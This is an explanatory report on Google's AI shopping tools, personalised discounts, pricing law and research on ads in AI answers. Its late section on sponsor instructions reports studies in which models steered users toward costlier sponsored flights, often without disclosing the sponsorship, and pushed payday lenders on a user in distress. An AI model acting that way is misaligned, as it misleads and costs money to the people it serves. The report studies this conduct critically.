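By early December 2026, the different ways to buy had reached different stages:

| Way to buy | Position |
|---|---|
| Native checkout on product listings | Live for selected retailers in the US, with expansion to other countries under way |
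| Universal Cart, a shared basket for products from several retailers | Launched in the US on 15 October |
| Cart transfer | Gradual rollout to selected US retailers |
| Native checkout from a Direct Offer | Announced in May, with no clear launch date |
| Purchases inside Business Agent | "Coming soon" in late October |

The launch date for Universal Cart comes from Schwartz (2026), in *Universal Cart Launches In Google Search*.

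Google's pages list different countries for the feature. On the help page that Schwartz quoted on 1 December, one sentence lists retailers in the US, Australia and India. Another limits the feature to signed-in adults in the US and to eligible retailers in India, Canada, Australia and the UK. Google's help page for retailers lists the US, Canada and Australia. The US is the only country where the evidence clearly shows an established service. Osmundson reported the expansion to Canada in November, but the Merchant Center tools for setting up the checkout won't be available there until 2027.

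It is also unclear whether Direct Offers has native checkout yet. In May, Google wrote that it had "added" native checkout to the format, but listed it among features "coming soon" and named no retailer whose Direct Offers already had it. A shopper who accepts 20% off the rug may therefore still have to buy it on the retailer's website.

There is no sign that purchases inside Business Agent have started. The tile shopper can ask how many boxes to buy but has to place the order elsewhere.

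If Google adds purchases to the chat, they might work the way its checkout guide describes. An AI assistant can help fill the basket, but it then hands over to an ordinary Google payment screen and takes no part in entering the address or paying. This would stop the model from inventing a delivery address or changing the total. It would not correct the agent's earlier mistakes, such as putting two boxes of tiles in the basket when the wall needed three.

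## Do personalised discounts amount to personalised prices?

If Google's AI shows a 20% Direct Offer on a $100 rug to one shopper but not to another, the first can buy it for $80 and the second pays $100. So a personalised discount is, in the plain sense, a personalised price. Google and its critics disagree about the narrower question of whether anyone pays more than they would if every shopper saw the same price. Critics fear what they call surveillance pricing, in which a company uses personal data to estimate what each customer will pay and charges accordingly.

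### The exchange between Owens and Google

Lindsay Owens runs the Groundwork Collaborative, a consumer economics think tank. On 11 January 2026, the day of Google's announcement, she wrote on X that the plans included "personalized upselling", which she described as using people's chat data to overcharge them. PPC Land reported that the post had 456,200 views.

Shopifreaks' *Google denies that it will use Universal Commerce Protocol for “surveillance pricing”* (2026) summarises the posts in which Owens then explained how she expected this to happen. Shoppers would press one general consent button, and Google would get their purchase histories from retailers. Google and the retailers would use the data to tailor offers and raise prices. Direct Offers would make people less sensitive to price, and the chat assistants would collect more data.

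Google replied on X within two days:

- Merchants may not show prices on Google that are higher than the prices on their own sites.
- Upselling means showing people more expensive products that might interest them, and the choice stays with the user.
- Direct Offers can lower a price or add a service such as free shipping, but "cannot be used to raise prices".

Storyboard18 reports that a Google spokesperson also told TechCrunch that Business Agent cannot change a retailer's prices based on data about an individual. This is the easiest of Google's statements to accept, because shoppers could not buy anything through the chat in January and apparently still can't.

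The first statement is weaker than it sounds, because Google's rule compares a shop's price on Google with the price on its own website, not what two shoppers pay. A retailer that raises the price on its website may also raise it on Google, and a retailer whose website shows different prices to different visitors would not obviously break the rule. PPC Land also notes that Google's limits are platform rules, not technical barriers, so Google could relax them later. Owens told one commenter that she worried more about what the protocol could eventually do than about what it did at launch.

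Google is right that upselling is an ordinary retail practice, but it can cost a shopper money without any price changing. *FTC proposal would require retailers to be transparent about personalized pricing* (Durbin, 2026) describes an example from a January 2025 preliminary report by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. A shopper whom a company has profiled as a new parent might see higher-priced baby thermometers on the first page of results. If the parent buys a $40 thermometer without seeing a suitable one at $15, they spend $25 more than they needed to, even though each thermometer's price is the same for everyone.

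### Senator Warren's letter

On 3 February, Elizabeth Warren, a Democratic senator from Massachusetts, sent Google's chief executive 12 questions and requested answers by 17 February. Warren (2026) asked what data Google and retailers would exchange, who would get special discounts, whether shoppers would see individual prices and how they would learn that a suggestion was an upsell. She also asked how Google would rank UCP partners' products against those of other shops.

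Google had not replied two days later, according to eWeek's *Senator Seeks Answers on Google’s Role in AI-Powered Shopping* (2026), and it does not appear to have published an answer since. Its later documents for retailers cover a few of Warren's points. Its checkout guide lists the order details that pass to the shop, and it tells retailers that native checkout does not affect how it ranks their products. Warren's questions about who gets a special discount and how Google would stop its partners from setting individual prices are still open.

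Google's documents support some of the claims in Warren's letter but not others. She quotes UCP's published roadmap, which lists personalised recommendations and upsells "based on user context" among its planned features. The roadmap is good evidence of what the protocol's developers intend, but it doesn't define "user context", so it was fair of her to ask whether the phrase includes location, health or financial data.

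Warren's most serious accusation is that Google admitted it would use sensitive data, such as health or financial information, to sell people more expensive products. She cites Google's post replying to Owens, which said retailers could show premium options "that people might be interested in". The post did not mention sensitive data or the basis for guessing people's interests. Android Authority's *US senator presses Google on Gemini's upcoming checkout tool potentially manipulating shoppers* (2026) presents the accusation alongside the post. Google may still use such data, but the post does not contain the admission Warren describes.

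Warren also criticises the instruction in UCP's developer documentation that, when shoppers link their account at a shop to Google's AI, "the scope complexity should be hidden in the consent screen". Warren reads this as hiding people's ability to choose which data they share. Google says it only means grouping several actions, such as creating, updating and cancelling an order, under one permission. Google's explanation is plausible, because long lists of technical permissions don't help shoppers. But a shopper given a single permission can't agree to order updates and refuse the rest, so Warren has identified a real loss of choice.

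Senator Elizabeth Warren's press office went further than she did, stating in *Warren Sounds the Alarm on Google’s New AI Shopping Partnerships* (2026) that businesses would make individual offers based on shoppers' Google account data. Google has said only that its AI uses "shopper intent and market context". Warren also warned that retailers' AI agents might learn to keep prices high together without any agreement, but she presented this as a risk and cited no document for it.

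### Two shoppers and one list price

Google says Direct Offers can only lower a price. Even if that is true of every offer it shows, shoppers could still pay more overall. In an invented example, a shop sells an online cookery course that costs it nothing to supply to one more person. Ana would pay up to $115 for it. Ben's limit is lower, and the table gives the results for two possible values of it.

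| | Ben would pay up to $90 | Ben would pay up to $50 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue if both pay Ben's limit | $180 | $100 |
| Revenue if the price is $115 for everyone | $115 | $115 |
| Best single price | $90 | $115 |
| Revenue with a $115 list price and a private discount for Ben | $205 | $165 |
| Effect of the private discount on Ana | Pays $25 more | None |
| Effect on Ben | Still pays $90 | Can now buy |

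If Ben would pay $90, a shop that has to choose one price charges $90 and sells to both Ana and Ben. With private discounts, it can list the course at $115 and give Ben $25 off. It sells the same number of courses but earns $25 more, all of it from Ana. The shop still follows Google's rule, because nobody pays more than the price on its website.

If Ben would pay only $50, the shop does better by charging $115 and losing him. A private discount then brings in $50 from a sale that would not have happened, and Ana pays what she would have paid anyway. Ben gains little at $50, the most he would pay, but at $45 he would be $5 better off. Steptoe's *Limits on Surveillance Pricing* makes the same point with a coupon for a product that a customer hasn't bought for several months. If the coupon prompts a purchase, the total benefit to buyer and seller goes up.

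So Google's rule and Owens's accusation can both be correct, for different products. What matters is the price the shop would have charged if it had to charge everyone the same. It would choose the lower price whenever

lower price > higher price × share of shoppers who would pay the higher price

With one Ana for every Ben, that share is half, and the shop sells to both if Ben would pay more than $57.50. The best price also depends on the mix of customers. Suppose Ben's limit is $50, but only four shoppers in ten are like Ana. Ten shoppers would bring in $500 at a price of $50 and $460 at $115, so the best single price is $50. A shop with private discounts could then raise the list price to $115 and charge each Ana $65 more. This discount appeared harmless in the table, but with this mix of customers it raises Ana's price by more than the harmful one did.

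### Why list prices might not rise yet

A shop that raises its list price risks losing every shopper like Ben who doesn't see the discount. With 100 shoppers like Ana and 100 like Ben, who will pay at most $90, a single price of $90 brings in $18,000. At a list price of $115, the shoppers like Ana spend $11,500, so the shop needs another $6,500 from those like Ben to match the $18,000. That takes 73 of them buying at a discounted price of $90. The higher list price therefore raises revenue only if the discount reaches nearly three-quarters of the shoppers like Ben.

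Direct Offers alone can't do that for most retailers, because they appear only in AI Mode. A shop that gets a tenth of its customers from AI Mode could reach at most about ten of the 100 Bens. With the higher list price, it would earn $12,400, down from $18,000. For now, it seems unlikely that a retailer would raise prices across its website because of this one format.

But retailers already send private discounts by email, through apps and in loyalty schemes, and Direct Offers add to those. If AI assistants come to handle most shopping, and most of them can show private deals, the 73 become much easier to reach. Better prediction has a similar effect, since a retailer loses the sale to someone like Ben whether the AI overlooks him or he never opens AI Mode.

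Competition also limits what Ana pays. If a rival sells a similar course for $95, and Ana knows it, the first shop can't charge her $115. AI Mode may help her, because it compares products from many shops in one answer. The protection is weakest for shoppers who don't compare, such as those who ask about one brand by name.

### Who gets the discount

The example also assumes that the discount goes to the person who would pay less. That person isn't necessarily the one with less money, though people often assume so. Someone with little money may be willing to pay a high price because they need the item urgently, while a wealthy shopper with time to spare may wait for a sale.

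Crowell & Moring's *FTC Proposes Enforcement Policy Statement on Personalized Pricing* (2026) lists several examples of such urgency from the FTC's draft policy on personalised pricing. A hotel charges more when data indicates that a guest is travelling to a funeral. A ride-hailing company charges more to someone who hasn't installed a competitor's app. A food delivery company charges more to people who seem unlikely to leave home.

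A business could use discounts to get the same results as personalised prices. Suppose a hotel lists a room at $150 and lets an AI offer some travellers a rate of $120. One traveller asks about hotels for a weekend break and mentions two other cities. Another asks for a room near a church where a funeral will take place on Friday. A system that aims to win bookings the hotel would not otherwise get should give the discount to the first traveller, because the second will come anyway. The mourner then pays $30 more than the tourist without anyone at the hotel having to decide to charge mourners more.

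Google has not published which parts of a conversation its AI may use to choose who sees a hotel offer. A list of signals the AI may not use, such as bereavement, illness and money trouble, would answer this concern better than the rule about website prices. A retailer's rule of giving the discount to everyone who asks would also answer it better.

In *NYC to bar surveillance pricing as momentum for bans grows nationwide* (Smalley, 2026), George Slover of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, says shoppers stand to lose the anonymity they more or less had when a shop set its price. In AI Mode, people explain what they want and why, often before they have seen a price.

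### Evidence on who gains

The *Federal Trade Commission’s Proposed Enforcement Policy Statement Regarding Personalized Pricing* (2026) contains the best short review of the research. The agency concludes that personalised pricing probably raises profits, that some consumers gain while others lose, and that consumers are less likely to benefit as the methods become more sophisticated. It calls the research limited and says nobody knows well how widely businesses use the practice.

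Two of the studies behind that summary use evidence from real markets. In *Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare* (2023), Jean-Pierre Dubé and Sanjog Misra wrote that theirs may be the first study to document both the feasibility and the effects of personalised pricing on a large scale. They concluded that the effect on consumers depends on what data the company has. Nicholas Buchholz and colleagues (2025) studied auctions of cab rides, and they also treat the overall effect as something researchers have to measure in each market. Both findings fit the cookery course example, where changing Ben's limit or the mix of customers reversed the result. The studies give reason to expect that some consumers will gain from Direct Offers and others will lose, but they don't show how many of each, because neither tested discounts selected by an AI assistant.

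Andrew Rhodes and Jidong Zhou (2024) found that when sellers compete, consumers can be worse off if only some companies can personalise prices than if all or none can. A pilot with selected advertisers looks most like the first situation. The comparison is loose, though, because Direct Offers let a retailer choose between a list price and a few deals, while economic models often let a company set a separate price for each person.

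The public evidence that retailers already do this is patchy. The FTC's preliminary report found that grocers, clothing companies and others hired outside firms to help individualise online prices, using shoppers' locations, browsing histories and how long they left items in a basket. Smalley mentions a reporter at a San Francisco news outlet who changed a browser's location and found that people in Phoenix and the Midwest would pay less for the same New York hotel rooms. She also says Target paid $5 million in 2022 to settle a lawsuit by Californian prosecutors, who accused it of showing customers lower prices in the car park than inside the shop. These cases show that location can affect prices, but none shows an AI judging a person's budget from a conversation.

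Neither Owens, in the posts that Shopifreaks quotes, nor Warren names a retailer that raised its list prices because of Direct Offers, but both were writing within weeks of the launch, when such evidence was unlikely to exist. A researcher could test for an effect by comparing the list prices of brands in the pilot, such as Samsonite and Rugs USA, with those of similar brands outside it, before and after January 2026. Even if a clear gap opened, Direct Offers might not be the cause, because a brand could have changed its prices for other reasons when it joined the pilot.

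### New York's disclosure law

US law on personalised prices changed quickly in 2025 and 2026, and New York's law is the most likely to affect Direct Offers. Under the Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act, a business that sets a price with an algorithm that uses personal data must show this notice beside the price: "THIS PRICE WAS SET BY AN ALGORITHM USING YOUR PERSONAL DATA". The Fashion Law's *Algorithmic Pricing on Notice* reports that a federal court upheld the act against a free speech challenge, ruling that the notice was "plainly factual".

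*N.Y. General Business Law Section 349-A* defines personal data broadly, as anything that someone could reasonably link to a particular consumer or device. It has exceptions for insurers and financial institutions, and for a price below the one in a customer's existing subscription, but no general exception for discounts. The subscription exception would be unnecessary if the law didn't cover lower prices, so the text gives some support to the view that a targeted discount counts as a personalised price.

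Lawyers and officials have also read the act as covering personalised discounts, though cautiously. Proskauer (2026), a law firm, advises that targeted discounts may fall under the act if they rely on identifiable personal data. The same analysis on LexBlog leaves open whether businesses need the notice on every kind of promotional message. According to *New York’s Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Law Takes Effect* (2025), New York's attorney general said shoppers most often encounter algorithmic pricing in apps and loyalty programmes that tailor discounts.

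One of two questions a court would have to decide about a Direct Offer is whether an algorithm "sets" the price. The retailer could argue that its staff chose both the $100 and $80 prices, and that Google's AI only chose an advertisement. The shopper could answer that the AI decides which price they pay. That argument became stronger in May, when Google announced that Gemini would build deals from a retailer's promotions.

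The other question is whether the AI used personal data. If it chooses offers based on a signed-in user's conversation, that data is easy to link to a person. If it uses only a single question from an anonymous user, the retailer has a better defence, though the act also covers data linked to a device.

It is also unclear who would have to print the notice. The duty falls on a business that both sets the price and advertises it, directly or indirectly. The retailer does both, but Google has the data and controls what appears on the page. The "Sponsored deal" label would not be enough, because it shows that a business paid for the position without mentioning shoppers' data. The attorney general must first order a business to fix a violation. A court can then impose a penalty of up to $1,000 per violation, without proof that anyone lost money.

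### Later state and city laws

Lawmakers who have gone beyond requiring disclosure have mostly still allowed discounts. Maryland's law took effect on 1 October 2026 and forbids large food shops and delivery services to use personal data to set a higher price for a particular person, according to Venable's *Maryland Leads Wave of State Surveillance Pricing Regulation* (2026). MultiState, which tracks state legislation, notes that businesses there can still offer discounts, loyalty programmes and promotional prices. New Jersey's law also covers groceries. None of the brands Google has named as Direct Offers users is a grocer, so neither law is likely to affect them.

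Connecticut's law is much broader and covers retailers generally, but it has exceptions for discounts, as News From The States' *States begin banning ‘surveillance pricing’ that uses personal data to charge more* (2026) explains. From July 2027 it will also require a notice saying "THIS PRICE WAS INCREASED USING YOUR PERSONAL DATA", which shows that its drafters saw the problem as price increases. If a shop lists the cookery course at $115 for everyone and gives Ben $25 off, it has used Ben's data to lower his price, not Ana's data to increase hers. Ana still pays $25 more than Ben because she pays the higher list price.

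New York City's council passed a ban on surveillance pricing by 44 votes to 5 on 12 November. EPIC's *New York City Becomes the Latest City to Ban Surveillance Pricing* says the bill defines this as setting a price with an algorithm that uses personal data to offer customers different prices for the same product. A Direct Offer could meet that definition. The bill exempts "bona fide discounts and rewards that are legitimate and transparent", such as loyalty programmes and student discounts. A retailer might struggle to call a Direct Offer transparent, because nobody outside Google can find out how to get one, whereas the rules for a student discount are public.

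| Law or policy | Position in autumn 2026 | Would it reach a targeted discount? |
|---|---|---|
| New York State disclosure act | In force | Probably, if the AI uses personal data; it requires a notice and does not ban the discount |
| Maryland | In force since 1 October | No; groceries only, and discounts are allowed |
| New Jersey | Signed in July | Only for groceries, if at all |
| Connecticut | Signed in June; notice rule from July 2027 | Probably not, because of the exception for discounts |
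| Seattle | Signed in October | Unclear |
| New York City | Passed on 12 November, awaiting the mayor's signature | Possibly, if the discount is not "transparent" |
| New York State ban | Passed in June, still unsigned in mid-November | Unclear |
| FTC draft policy | Proposed on 19 August | Lawyers disagree |

### The Federal Trade Commission

The FTC has no power to ban personalised pricing outright, as its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, acknowledged when the FTC published its draft policy in August. It can act against unfair or deceptive practices under Section 5 of the FTC Act. Under the draft, a business that personalises prices where customers don't expect it should clearly disclose that the price is personalised, on what basis, and with what types of data. Comments closed on 25 September, after an extension reported in DLA Piper's *FTC seeks comment on proposed enforcement policy statement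 regarding personalized pricing* (2026). The policy would create no new legal duties, and the FTC can bring a case under Section 5 without it.

Two law firms read the draft differently on discounts. Crowell & Moring includes individual discounts and coupons in its definition of personalised pricing and advises clients to disclose them. InfoLawGroup's *The Price Is Right, Just Not the Same for Everyone* finds that the draft does not address coupons and loyalty discounts, and lists them among practices the FTC is probably not targeting. It adds that the draft has no exception for a business that lowers a personalised base price, and suggests that retailers ask the FTC to clarify this.

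InfoLawGroup is probably right about the FTC's priorities, because the agency's examples involve companies charging vulnerable or hurried people more. But the draft's reasoning could also apply to Ana. The draft assumes that people who see a listed price expect everyone else to see the same one, and argues that those who don't know about personalised pricing can't avoid it by going to another shop or declining to buy. Ana sees $115, assumes that is the price, and doesn't look further. A discount would be easier to challenge if the shop had raised the list price to pay for it, since the FTC treats a higher price disguised as a discount as deceptive.

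On 28 October, the FTC ordered nine companies, including Walmart and Target but not Google, to explain how they use personal data in setting prices or pay. Walmart and Target both helped develop UCP. The FTC wants to know whether prices vary with loyalty programme membership as well as with analysis of personal data, so its findings should cover some discounts. According to Durbin (2026), in *FTC orders Walmart, Delta and others to share how they use personal data*, Target says it does not use personal information to raise prices, while Walmart's chief executive says the company does not use income, shopping history or willingness to pay to set prices at all. Target's promise leaves it free to lower prices for some customers, so it would allow a private discount that an AI chose by willingness to pay. Such a discount would be hard to reconcile with Walmart's promise.

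The notices in these laws reach the wrong shopper when the personalised price is a discount. New York's notice has to appear beside the price that the algorithm set, so Ben, who is getting $25 off, would read that a business had used his personal data, while Ana would see an ordinary price of $115 with no notice. A line beside the list price saying that some shoppers get a discount would prompt Ana to ask for one or look elsewhere. Retailers would dislike that line because, if most shoppers like Ana asked, the shop would be back to selling the course at $90.

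## Do shoppers notice and follow paid content in AI answers?

A "Sponsored" label helps shoppers only if they notice it and take it into account. Experiments so far give some reason to doubt that they do either, particularly when a chatbot promotes a product in its own words. Most of Google's ads in AI Mode instead appear in a labelled block separate from the answer, and there is much less evidence about how people respond to that design.

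### Three ways to put an ad in an answer

A company can place a labelled card beside or below the AI's answer, add a labelled product to the answer's list of recommendations, or have the model promote the product in its own sentences. Reuters Institute's *Advertising was always going to come for AI chatbots* describes a similar range, from obvious ad blocks to commercial content embedded in the text. Google has formats close to all three, though none is an exact match:

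| Design | Closest Google formats | How they differ |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled card beside or below the answer | Sponsored blocks in AI Mode, including multiturn ads | Some headings read like part of the answer |
| Labelled item in a list of recommendations | Highlighted Answers; Direct Offers shown in the answer | A Direct Offer adds a discount to a recommended product |
| Promotion written into the answer | Conversational Discovery ads; Business Agent for Leads | Gemini writes the text inside a labelled ad |

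Google seems to normally show ads in blocks separate from its AI Overviews. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) examined 7,583 results pages with an overview and found search ads on 164 of them, none inside the overview. Most of the searches were for information or trending topics, so shopping searches would probably have produced more ads, and perhaps some inside the overview, where Google allows them.

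### Promotion written into the answer

In an early experiment on this design, Tang, Sun and colleagues built a chatbot that worked product mentions into its replies (*GenAI Advertising*, 2024). They gave 179 people in the United States everyday tasks, such as making a meal plan or drafting a cover letter. Some people used a version without ads, some got unlabelled ads, and the rest got ads with a small "Sponsored" link in the corner of the reply. The participants did not know the experiment was about advertising, according to the researchers' AIhub article, *You probably wouldn't notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads* (2026).

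Depending on the group, 67% to 88% of people shown ads noticed products or brands, but fewer recognised them as advertising. About half of those shown the "Sponsored" link said they had not noticed it, and hardly anyone clicked it. People found the chatbot more credible and helpful with unlabelled ads than with no ads, but they trusted it less when the ads were labelled.

The experiment is a limited guide to shopping because each group had only about 60 people, the chatbot promoted a product whenever one was remotely relevant, and nobody had to choose or buy anything. A "Sponsored" link in the corner of a long reply is also easier to miss than a heading above a block of products.

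Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, measured choices as well. They asked 2,012 regular readers of ebooks to pick one from a catalogue of 5,495, believing they would receive it. The researchers had randomly made a fifth of the books "sponsored". Some people used an ordinary search page, and the others used a chatbot running on one of five AI models, including Gemini 3 Pro. Each of the five groups had about 400 people:

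| What people used | Chose a sponsored book | Identification score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot with sponsored books first and neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to promote sponsored books | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to promote them subtly | 40.7% | 9.5% |

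The researchers asked people whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which books the system had favoured. The identification score is the share of the books they named that were sponsored, and people who noticed no bias scored zero.

Both the neutral chatbot and the unlabelled one instructed to promote sponsored books showed those books first, but 26.8% of people chose one with the neutral chatbot, compared with 61.2% with the persuasive one. Replacing the search page with a neutral chatbot made a difference of only about four percentage points, which could have been chance. The model's wording therefore mattered far more than the chat format.

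The persuasive chatbots wrote about 67 more words on sponsored books than on the others. They praised the sponsored books and linked them to the reader's tastes, and they attached warnings to the other books or described them flatly. Playing down the other books predicted readers' choices better than praising the sponsored ones did. The researchers did not control which tactics a model used in each conversation, so this is only a correlation, and some readers may have been easier to persuade for other reasons.

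Salvi and colleagues conclude that labels are not enough, because the drop from 61.2% to 55.5% in people choosing a sponsored book was not statistically significant. Labels could still have an effect, since the reported margins of error mean the true difference could plausibly be anything from a fall of about 12 percentage points to a rise of one. The group with labels also got a warning and took part about two weeks after the group without them, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the word "Sponsored". Even a 12-point fall would leave nearly half of people choosing a sponsored book, more than twice the 20% expected from random choice.

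The identification scores are harder to interpret because a reader who saw the "Sponsored" labels but thought the advice was fair might truthfully have answered that the chatbot wasn't biased. The 35.1% in the labelled group therefore shows that many people did not connect the label with slanted advice, though they may have seen it.

Persuasion did not clearly lead people to choose books they wanted less. When the researchers offered $1 in place of the book, between 30% and 39% of each group kept the book, with no significant differences between groups. After they revealed which books were sponsored, the share who kept theirs fell by about five percentage points in the three persuasion groups and by only 1.2 points in the search group. The books cost $7.40 on average, and the sponsored ones were no more expensive or worse than the rest, so a bad choice cost little, whereas a shopper persuaded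 to buy an expensive fridge could lose a lot more.

In Google's Conversational Discovery ads, Gemini writes something favourable about an advertiser's product, as these chatbots do. But the text appears in a labelled ad, and Google describes no way for an advertiser to make AI Mode write less favourably about other products. If much of the chatbots' persuasive effect comes from playing down the alternatives, an ad that can only praise its own product should be less persuasive. The 61.2% figure is therefore a poor forecast for any of Google's current formats.

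### Sponsored items in a list

Salvi's neutral chatbot is the closest comparison for a Highlighted Answer. It placed one sponsored book at the front of each set of five and described it no more favorably than the rest. People chose a sponsored book 26.8% of the time, above the 20% expected from random choice. But those books had no label, while Google labels its ads, so the result may overstate how often people would choose a Highlighted Answer.

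The study also bears on Google's claim that shoppers click sponsored items in AI Mode's product lists about as often as unpaid ones. With the neutral chatbot, people chose sponsored books only slightly more often than they would have by choosing at random, yet hardly any identified which books the system had favoured. Google's labels may well make its ads more noticeable than those books were, but click rates alone can't show whether they do.

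For an advertiser, appearing in the list may matter more than ranking high in it. *From Prompt to Purchase* (2026) analysed browsing, search and chat records that people had agreed to share, and found that an AI assistant's mention of a brand can move people towards it even if they had shown no earlier interest. If this also holds for labelled ads, a Highlighted Answer could be worth a lot to a language app that AI Mode would otherwise leave out. But the records did not cover paid mentions, and shoppers may trust a recommendation less when they know someone paid for it.

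*ChatGPT Can't Sell (And That's Probably a Good Thing)* (2026) reports Farmer and Harding's (2026) finding that explicit signs of a profit motive can reduce what people will pay for a product recommended by an AI, compared with one recommended by a person. A "Sponsored" label might therefore lower the price a shopper will accept, even if they still like the product. Direct Offers could partly avoid this problem because the label comes with a lower price. Neither Tang nor Salvi tested a discount, so it's unclear whether 20% off makes people overlook the label or look at the offer more carefully.

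### Labelled ads below the answer

In *LLMAdBench*, Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied where people prefer an ad to appear. They took 258 conversations with AI models and matched each with a short ad, typically 25 words in an answer of 194. They put the ad before the answer, early in it, late in it or after it, and produced each version with and without a "Sponsored" label. Reviewers compared the versions in pairs and made 18,576 judgments on questions such as which read more smoothly, which had the more noticeable ad and which ad they would click if they had to choose.

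People tended to prefer positions where the ad was harder to notice. They preferred labelled ads closer to the end of the answer than unlabelled ones. An unlabelled ad in the middle can pass as part of the text, but a label there interrupts the reader.

Google's sponsored blocks below the answer fit these preferences well. Its newer formats, such as Highlighted Answers and Direct Offers within the answer, put ads closer to the positions readers dislike once they know they are seeing an ad. Advertisers still have a reason to want these formats, because fewer people may notice an ad at the end.

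The benchmark does not show how the ads affect purchases. Its click question was hypothetical, and every version contained an ad, so reviewers could not choose an answer without one. *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* reports an April 2025 survey of 48 people, in which 64.6% considered ads in AI answers unacceptable and only 4.2% considered them acceptable. That sample is too small to represent shoppers, and people often use free services whose ads they dislike.

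Ai and colleagues also tested whether AI models could replace the human reviewers, which would make new ad formats much cheaper to test. Even the most consistent of eight leading models reversed about a quarter of its judgments when the researchers swapped the order of the two answers, so companies still need human reviewers to find out whether their ads annoy people.

The most useful test of Google's usual design would show some shoppers an ordinary AI Mode answer and others the same answer with a labelled block of ads below it. Researchers could compare what the two groups bought, what they paid and whether the second group knew which products were ads. Google could run this test on its own service, and Salvi's method would let outside researchers run a smaller version.

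### When a model has instructions to favour a sponsor

Other researchers have tested the models themselves by giving them a reason to recommend a sponsor. Google describes a different practice, in which AI Mode chooses its recommendations by relevance and a separate auction selects the ads. The tests show what could happen if a company put its commercial interests into the model's instructions.

*Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models as travel-booking assistants. The instructions encouraged, but did not require, each model to favour airlines that paid the booking company a commission. The model had to recommend either a sponsored flight or a similar one at roughly half the price.

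Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time, although it cost twice as much as a similar flight. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended it in 83% of trials and Gemini 3 Pro in 37%, one of the lower rates. On average, models recommended it to 64% of users who seemed well off and 49% of those who seemed poorer.

In a second test, the user asked to book a particular airline that was not a sponsor. Gemini 3 Pro mentioned a sponsored alternative in 66% of trials with poorer users and 93% with richer ones. It never hid the higher price, but when it mentioned the alternative, it usually failed to disclose the sponsorship (74% of cases with poorer users and 65% with richer ones). Other models often did the same. The researchers found no false statements about the flights. A company that wants reliable labels should have its software add them to the page, because a model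 may leave them out of its reply.

*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated the tests on ten openly available models and two older ones from OpenAI. In 46.9% of cases, the openly available models recommended the sponsored flight, which cost $1,200 to $1,500, over one that cost $500 to $700. If travellers always took the advice and the flights cost $1,350 and $600, the midpoints of those ranges, the sponsorship would cost each traveller about $350 on average.

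Maier and colleagues then had the user ask for a neutral comparison table before any recommendation. The sponsored rate fell to 1.0%, which would reduce the average cost to about $8. For the two OpenAI models, the rate fell from 53% to zero. The table shows the two prices side by side, so a model that recommends the more expensive flight has to do so with the lower price in view. Asking for a table is an easy precaution for shoppers who suspect biased advice, but many won't suspect it.

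A table also helps little when every option in it is bad. In another test, a user in financial distress asked for help and the sponsors were payday lenders, which make small loans at very high interest. The two OpenAI models promoted a payday lender in all 200 trials, and the other ten models did so in 958 of 1,000.

These rates depend heavily on the model and the method. Maier and colleagues found that GPT-4o recommended the sponsored flight in 45% of trials, while Wu's results implied about 71%, perhaps because OpenAI had changed the model in between. A faulty setting in an early version of their test produced a rate of 4.7%, whereas the original results implied about 65%. So the 37% for Gemini 3 Pro may not apply to a later Gemini model, or to the same model in a real shop.

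When Wu's team told the models to act only in the customer's interest, many recommended the sponsored flight less often. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini recommended it more in nearly every version of the test, often at rates above 90%. A company therefore can't assume that a model will follow instructions to put customers first, and would have to test each new model before using it to sell.

Business Agent is the Google tool most like the models in these tests, because its purpose is to help one retailer sell. It doesn't choose between rival shops' products, but it could still recommend a $9 tile when a $5 one from the same shop would do. Google has not published the agent's instructions, so outsiders can't tell whether the instructions favour any of the shop's products. Shoppers would do well to start by asking the agent for a table of all the suitable tiles, with prices.

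### Google's 75% figure

When Google announced its new AI Mode ads in May 2026, it wrote that 75% of people report "making faster, more confident decisions using AI Mode in Search". The figure comes from an online survey that Google commissioned from the research company Ipsos in December 2025. Ipsos questioned 13,189 adults in 25 countries who used AI Mode, AI Overviews or both for shopping and who had bought something in the past week that required some thought.

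In May, Google attributed the result to AI Mode alone, but it is more careful elsewhere. Its *AI-powered holiday season playbook* refers to "AI Mode and/or AI Overviews", and its *Rise of the super empowered consumer* (2026) also gives 75% for users of either product, but only for more confident decisions. Someone who used AI Overviews but had never opened AI Mode could therefore have contributed to the figure.

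Surveying only current users favours a positive answer, because people who find a tool unhelpful tend to stop using it. Suppose 1,000 people try AI search for shopping and 400 keep using it. If 300 of those 400 say it helps them decide, a survey of current users would show 75% agreement. If 120 of the 600 who stopped would also agree, the share among everyone who tried it is 42%.

The Ipsos survey also relies on people's own impressions, so it measures whether decisions felt faster, not how long they took. A shopper can also feel confident about a poor choice. In Salvi's experiment, people who used a chatbot were more satisfied with the experience than people who used the search page, but no more confident that their book was a good fit. The experiment involved different chatbots and a different task, but its result shows why a pleasant experience and a good decision need separate measures.

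Google did not extend ads in AI Mode beyond the United States until October 2026, ten months after the survey, so respondents in the other 24 countries who liked AI Mode were judging a service without ads. Some may have seen ads in AI Overviews, which Google had already launched in more countries, but Google does not report their answers separately. The figure may therefore partly reflect how much people like AI search without ads.

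PPC Land's *Why your customer decides in seconds now* reports another Google figure, from a guide based on an Ipsos survey of 52,345 people: 77% of AI Overview or AI Mode users agreed that the tools made their decisions faster. The article dates the survey to December 2024, three months before AI Mode launched, so either the date is wrong or the figure comes from another survey. Either way, the figure doesn't compare shoppers who saw ads with shoppers who didn't.

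### What the law requires of ad labels

US law doesn't prescribe a special label for ads in AI answers. Wu and colleagues note that the FTC Act's general ban on deceptive practices can cover a ranking that looks objective but is influenced by payment. In 2013 the FTC told search companies to separate paid results from unpaid ones with clear labels and visual cues, and said the principle would still apply as search took new forms. In its 2015 guidance on ads that resemble other content, the FTC recommended plain words such as "Ad" or "Advertisement". It warned that people may take "Sponsored by" to mean that a company paid for content without influencing it.

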